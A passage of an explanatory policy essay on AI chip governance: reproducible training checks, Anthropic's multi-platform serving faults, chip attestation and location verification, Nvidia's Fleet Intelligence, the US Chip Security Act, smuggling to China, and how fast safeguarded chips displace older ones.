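Training is harder to check because each step starts from the weights that the last step produced, so rounding differences build up. In 2024 Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh addressed this by calculating with extra digits, rounding at agreed points, and recording whether numbers close to a rounding boundary were rounded up or down. They reproduced training runs exactly across three types of Nvidia GPU. But their largest model was a small version of GPT-2, and all the chips came from one manufacturer, so their result falls far short of checking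 a frontier training run on TPUs.

### Anthropic's faults on several kinds of chip

Using several kinds of chip also makes it harder for a company to know what its model is doing. In August and September 2025, when Anthropic served Claude on Trainium, Nvidia GPUs and TPUs, three faults made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains the faults in unusual detail.

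| Fault | Began | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, rising to 16% in the worst hour |
| Wrong setting on TPU servers | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and errors in code |
| Compiler bug on TPUs | 25 August | The most likely token sometimes disappeared |

The compiler bug started with a rounding problem. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers noticed that the most likely token was sometimes missing from the model's choices, and they added a workaround. The model calculated probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the TPU's compiler had converted some operations to 32 bits to save time, so different parts of the program could rank different tokens as the most likely. In August 2025 the engineers fixed this mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a separate bug in a fast,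 approximate method of finding the top tokens. The second bug appeared only with certain batch sizes, and could come and go depending on whether debugging tools were on.

Anthropic didn't start repairing the faults until early September and finished on 18 September. Its tests had missed them, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The symptoms also differed between platforms, so users' complaints didn't point to any one cause.

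The variety of chips may not have caused any of these faults. The routing fault had no stated connection with any type of chip, and a company that used only TPUs could have had the other two. Variety adds the work of testing every change on every platform, and confusion when only some users have a problem. It also limited the damage, because people who used Claude through Amazon's and Google's cloud services were not affected by either TPU fault.

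If a safety evaluator tests a model on GPUs, the version that some users get from TPUs may behave a little differently, and the difference may not produce an error message, as with the silent fault that Yu found on Huawei's chips. Anthropic said it would start running quality tests continuously on its live systems, which is probably the best way to address this problem.

### What engineers can add after a chip is sold

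Repeating a computation requires the company's cooperation but no special chip. Some researchers and lawmakers want the chips themselves to supply evidence or enforce limits, through what they call hardware-enabled mechanisms.

Many of these proposals build on confidential computing, which encrypts data on its way to the chip and isolates the running program, so that even the server's owner shouldn't be able to read the data. The chip also holds a secret key from its manufacturer, with which it can sign a statement of its identity and the software it is running. This is called attestation. The H100 was Nvidia's first GPU with full confidential computing, and software updates can't give older chips the same protected circuits.

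Location verification can build on the same key. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip signs its reply. The response time limits how far away the chip can be, because a smuggler can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than light. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 500 km away, since the signal has to travel there and back. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

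This method is meant to catch people who smuggle advanced chips to China in violation of US export controls. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that Nvidia built such a check as an optional software update, at first for its Blackwell chips, and was exploring support for the older Hopper (which includes the H100) and Ampere generations. The resulting tool, Fleet Intelligence, uses a program on the customer's server that sends data about the chips to Nvidia. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the program runs on Hopper, Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, but offers attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Since Transformer describes a successful demonstration with H100s, the gap for Hopper may reflect Nvidia's choices more than a missing component.

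| Safeguard | For chips already in use | What needs new silicon |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory reports from servers | Software is enough | Nothing |
| Location check by signal delay | Software or firmware, if the chip has a protected key | The protected key |
| Confidential computing | Operators can turn it on for H100s and later chips | Encryption and isolation on older chips |
| Licence needed to run | Firmware could probably provide a weak version | Circuits that the owner can't bypass |
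| Limits on links between chips | Firmware could perhaps provide a weak version | Circuits that the owner can't bypass |

Firmware is the built-in software that starts and controls a chip. In 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND described the last two safeguards in the table. Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it has a valid signed licence. If its links were limited, a chip could exchange data quickly with a fixed group of other chips but could not join a much larger cluster. It could still serve a model to users but would be poorly suited to training a very large one.

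A smuggler would not install an optional update. Location checks would still be useful, because a chip's failure to respond is itself informative. If a distributor in Malaysia buys 10,000 chips and none of them reply, inspectors know whom to visit. But licences and limits on links have to work against an owner who doesn't want them, so their effectiveness depends heavily on whether the owner can refuse the firmware or restore an older version.

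### The Chip Security Act

The main American proposal, the Chip Security Act, would require much less than new chip hardware. Senator Tom Cotton and several members of the House introduced it in May 2025. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated July, would allow compliance through regular inspections of the buyer's site, certificates from an American company that still controls the chips, or location checks through software or firmware. The version that the House Rules Committee (2025) received in August would have the Commerce Department require location verification within a year of the law's enactment, using technology already feasible when the law was enacted.

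That wording avoids the long wait for a new chip design, but it applies before a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. Chips already abroad would be exempt as long as they stayed with the same owner in the same country.

The bill moved slowly until March 2026, when prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia's processors to Chinese buyers. A week later the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill, as Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported. The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025), a page that tracks the bill, lists the vote as 42–0. By July the bill's supporters expected to attach it and two other measures on chip exports to the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Senator Banks's office, 2026).

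The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. As of 3 December 2026, it was close to becoming law but had not passed. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to put the Act and two other measures into the final defence bill. Congress had not yet released or voted on that bill, although it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

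On 30 November, before the vote, Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies that specialise in AI to use Fleet Intelligence, and that it would inspect customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company hasn't announced any penalty for customers who refuse.

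### What Nvidia and security researchers object to

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly objected that the bill's requirements were new, untested and possibly infeasible. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could certainly do it, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which draws on an interview in MIT Technology Review. The representatives put nothing in writing and Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account, but the requirement it announced two weeks later makes the industry's objection hard to defend.

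Nvidia has a better argument against mechanisms that can turn a chip off. David Reber, its chief security officer, wrote in August 2025 that a built-in kill switch would help hackers and hostile governments. Whoever stole the key that signs the licences could stop every chip that depends on it, including those in hospitals and banks. The problem is the same as with a flaw in widely shared code, except that nobody can patch the hardware. The Chip Security Act wouldn't let anyone disable chips, but Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would make each advanced processor check its licence before it connects.

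Location checks don't need a kill switch, and TRT World reports that security specialists think engineers can build them without weakening the chip or exposing customers' data. The Chinese government is not convinced, and its internet regulator has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors. Nvidia denies having any.

Physical attacks are a more basic problem, because confidential computing mainly protects data from other software and remote attackers, while a smuggler has physical access to the machine. In October 2025 researchers, mostly from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, presented an attack called TEE.fail. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they read data passing between a server's processor and its memory and recovered secret signing keys. They didn't extract a key from an Nvidia GPU, but they could use the processor's keys to make a GPU appear protected when it wasn't.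 A determined state could therefore probably defeat some of these safeguards. The safeguards would still make large-scale smuggling more expensive, because the smuggler would have to tamper with thousands of machines.

### How fast new chips outnumber old ones

Suppose that from today every new chip has a safeguard and no existing chip does. If total computing capacity is K and grows by a factor of G each year, it will be K × Gᵗ after t years. The old chips still provide at most K, and less if some wear out. The share of capacity without the safeguard is therefore at most

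K / (K × Gᵗ) = G⁻ᵗ

With G = 2.5, the share after two years is 1/6.25, or 16 percent. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the capacity of AI chips from all the major designers had grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. That seems the best figure to use for G, though growth may slow if electricity or money runs short.

| Growth per year (G) | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
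|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 67% | 44% | 30% |
| 2.5 | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| 3.3 | 30% | 9% | 3% |

These percentages understate the problem of the installed base, because growth reduces the old chips' share of the total but not their number. Epoch estimated the world's stock at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s at the end of 2025. If none of those chips had the safeguard and none wore out, all of that computing capacity would still be running without it in 2028.

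Far fewer chips are enough to train a powerful model. Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia's chips had reached China in three months. If each cost $30,000, that is about 33,000 chips. If they were H100s in one cluster, running at 40 percent of their peak speed for 100 days, they would perform about 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly five times Epoch's estimate for training GPT-4. In October 2026 Nvidia called the diversion insignificant next to the capacity China already has. The diverted chips may be a small share of that capacity, but they could still train a model that would have led the world a few years ago.

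Anyone trying to build the most capable model in 2028 will probably need new chips, so a safeguard on new chips would reach them. It would not stop somebody from using old chips that lack it to train a dangerous model that is well behind the best. People who want to avoid the safeguard will pay extra for old chips, so they will end up with a disproportionate share of them.

Delaying a safeguard leaves much more capacity unprotected. Chips made before the safeguard will account for 9 percent of capacity two years after it is introduced, whether that happens now or later. But with G at 3.3, waiting two years to introduce it means starting with about 11 times as much unprotected capacity, equivalent to more than 160 million H100s. Collingridge's dilemma is unusually acute here because a new chip takes two to three years to develop, and a safeguard designed in a hurry could contain a flaw that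 nobody can repair.

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs so far. Even if all were Blackwell chips, each equivalent to roughly 2.5 H100s, they would amount to less than 2 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025.

### Concentrated supply and a separate Chinese stack

Putting a safeguard on every new AI chip is realistic only because so few companies make these chips. Epoch estimates that Nvidia's chips provide over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power and that Google's and Amazon's provide most of the rest. All three companies are American, and a single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes nearly all of their advanced chips. The US Commerce Department can therefore reach most of the market by regulating a few firms. Nvidia can also press foreign customers to install a tool, because they will want its next generation of chips.

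This power doesn't depend much on CUDA. If AI agents make it easy to leave Nvidia, most customers will go to AMD, Google or Amazon, which are subject to the same American laws.

However, concentrated production has not prevented smuggling so far, and controls at the factory are of little use if nobody knows where the chips go next. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that on 3 December he told senators he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia's chips into China, but maintained that the company had followed the rules. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that shell companies in countries such as Malaysia typically import the chips legally, relabel them, ship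 them to China and then disappear.

Location checks don't prevent a Chinese company from renting chips in another country over the internet. A chip in Malaysia would pass every location check while training a model for a customer in Beijing. Commerce Department rules on this kind of remote access took effect on 19 November 2026.

Critics of export controls argue that they push China to build its own chips and software, which no American safeguard would cover. Each fault that a developer such as Yu fixes on Huawei's chips makes them easier for the next person to use, and the same process helped CUDA. Companies that can't buy Nvidia's chips have a strong reason to make these repairs. If Chinese chips came to provide a tenth of new capacity, the share of capacity without the safeguard would level off at 10 percent instead of falling towards zero.

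The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, argues that broad export restrictions drive buyers to Chinese chips, whereas location checks would let American companies export more without supplying smugglers. This is plausible for countries such as Malaysia. It is less convincing for China, because Congress plans to pass the Chip Security Act alongside the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, whether or not the chips are tracked.

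It is hard to say how much of China's effort to build its own chips the controls have caused. The Chinese government wanted a domestic chip industry before they existed, and its suspicion that American chips contain backdoors gives it another reason to avoid them. When the Trump administration allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind Blackwell, analysts doubted that China would let its companies buy it. Eastland reports that Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s and expects no revenue from China, although it earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October. Chinese developers therefore might not return to Nvidia if the controls were loosened, but tighter controls would remove any option they still have to use its chips.

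I think the case for enforceable safeguards is stronger than the case against them for the next few years, because a separate Chinese stack still has to catch up in manufacturing and software. The case for them weakens with each year they are delayed. Checks that repeat a computation and tolerate small differences are less exposed to this problem, because they need an auditor with the model's weights and some suitable chips, which could be Huawei's.
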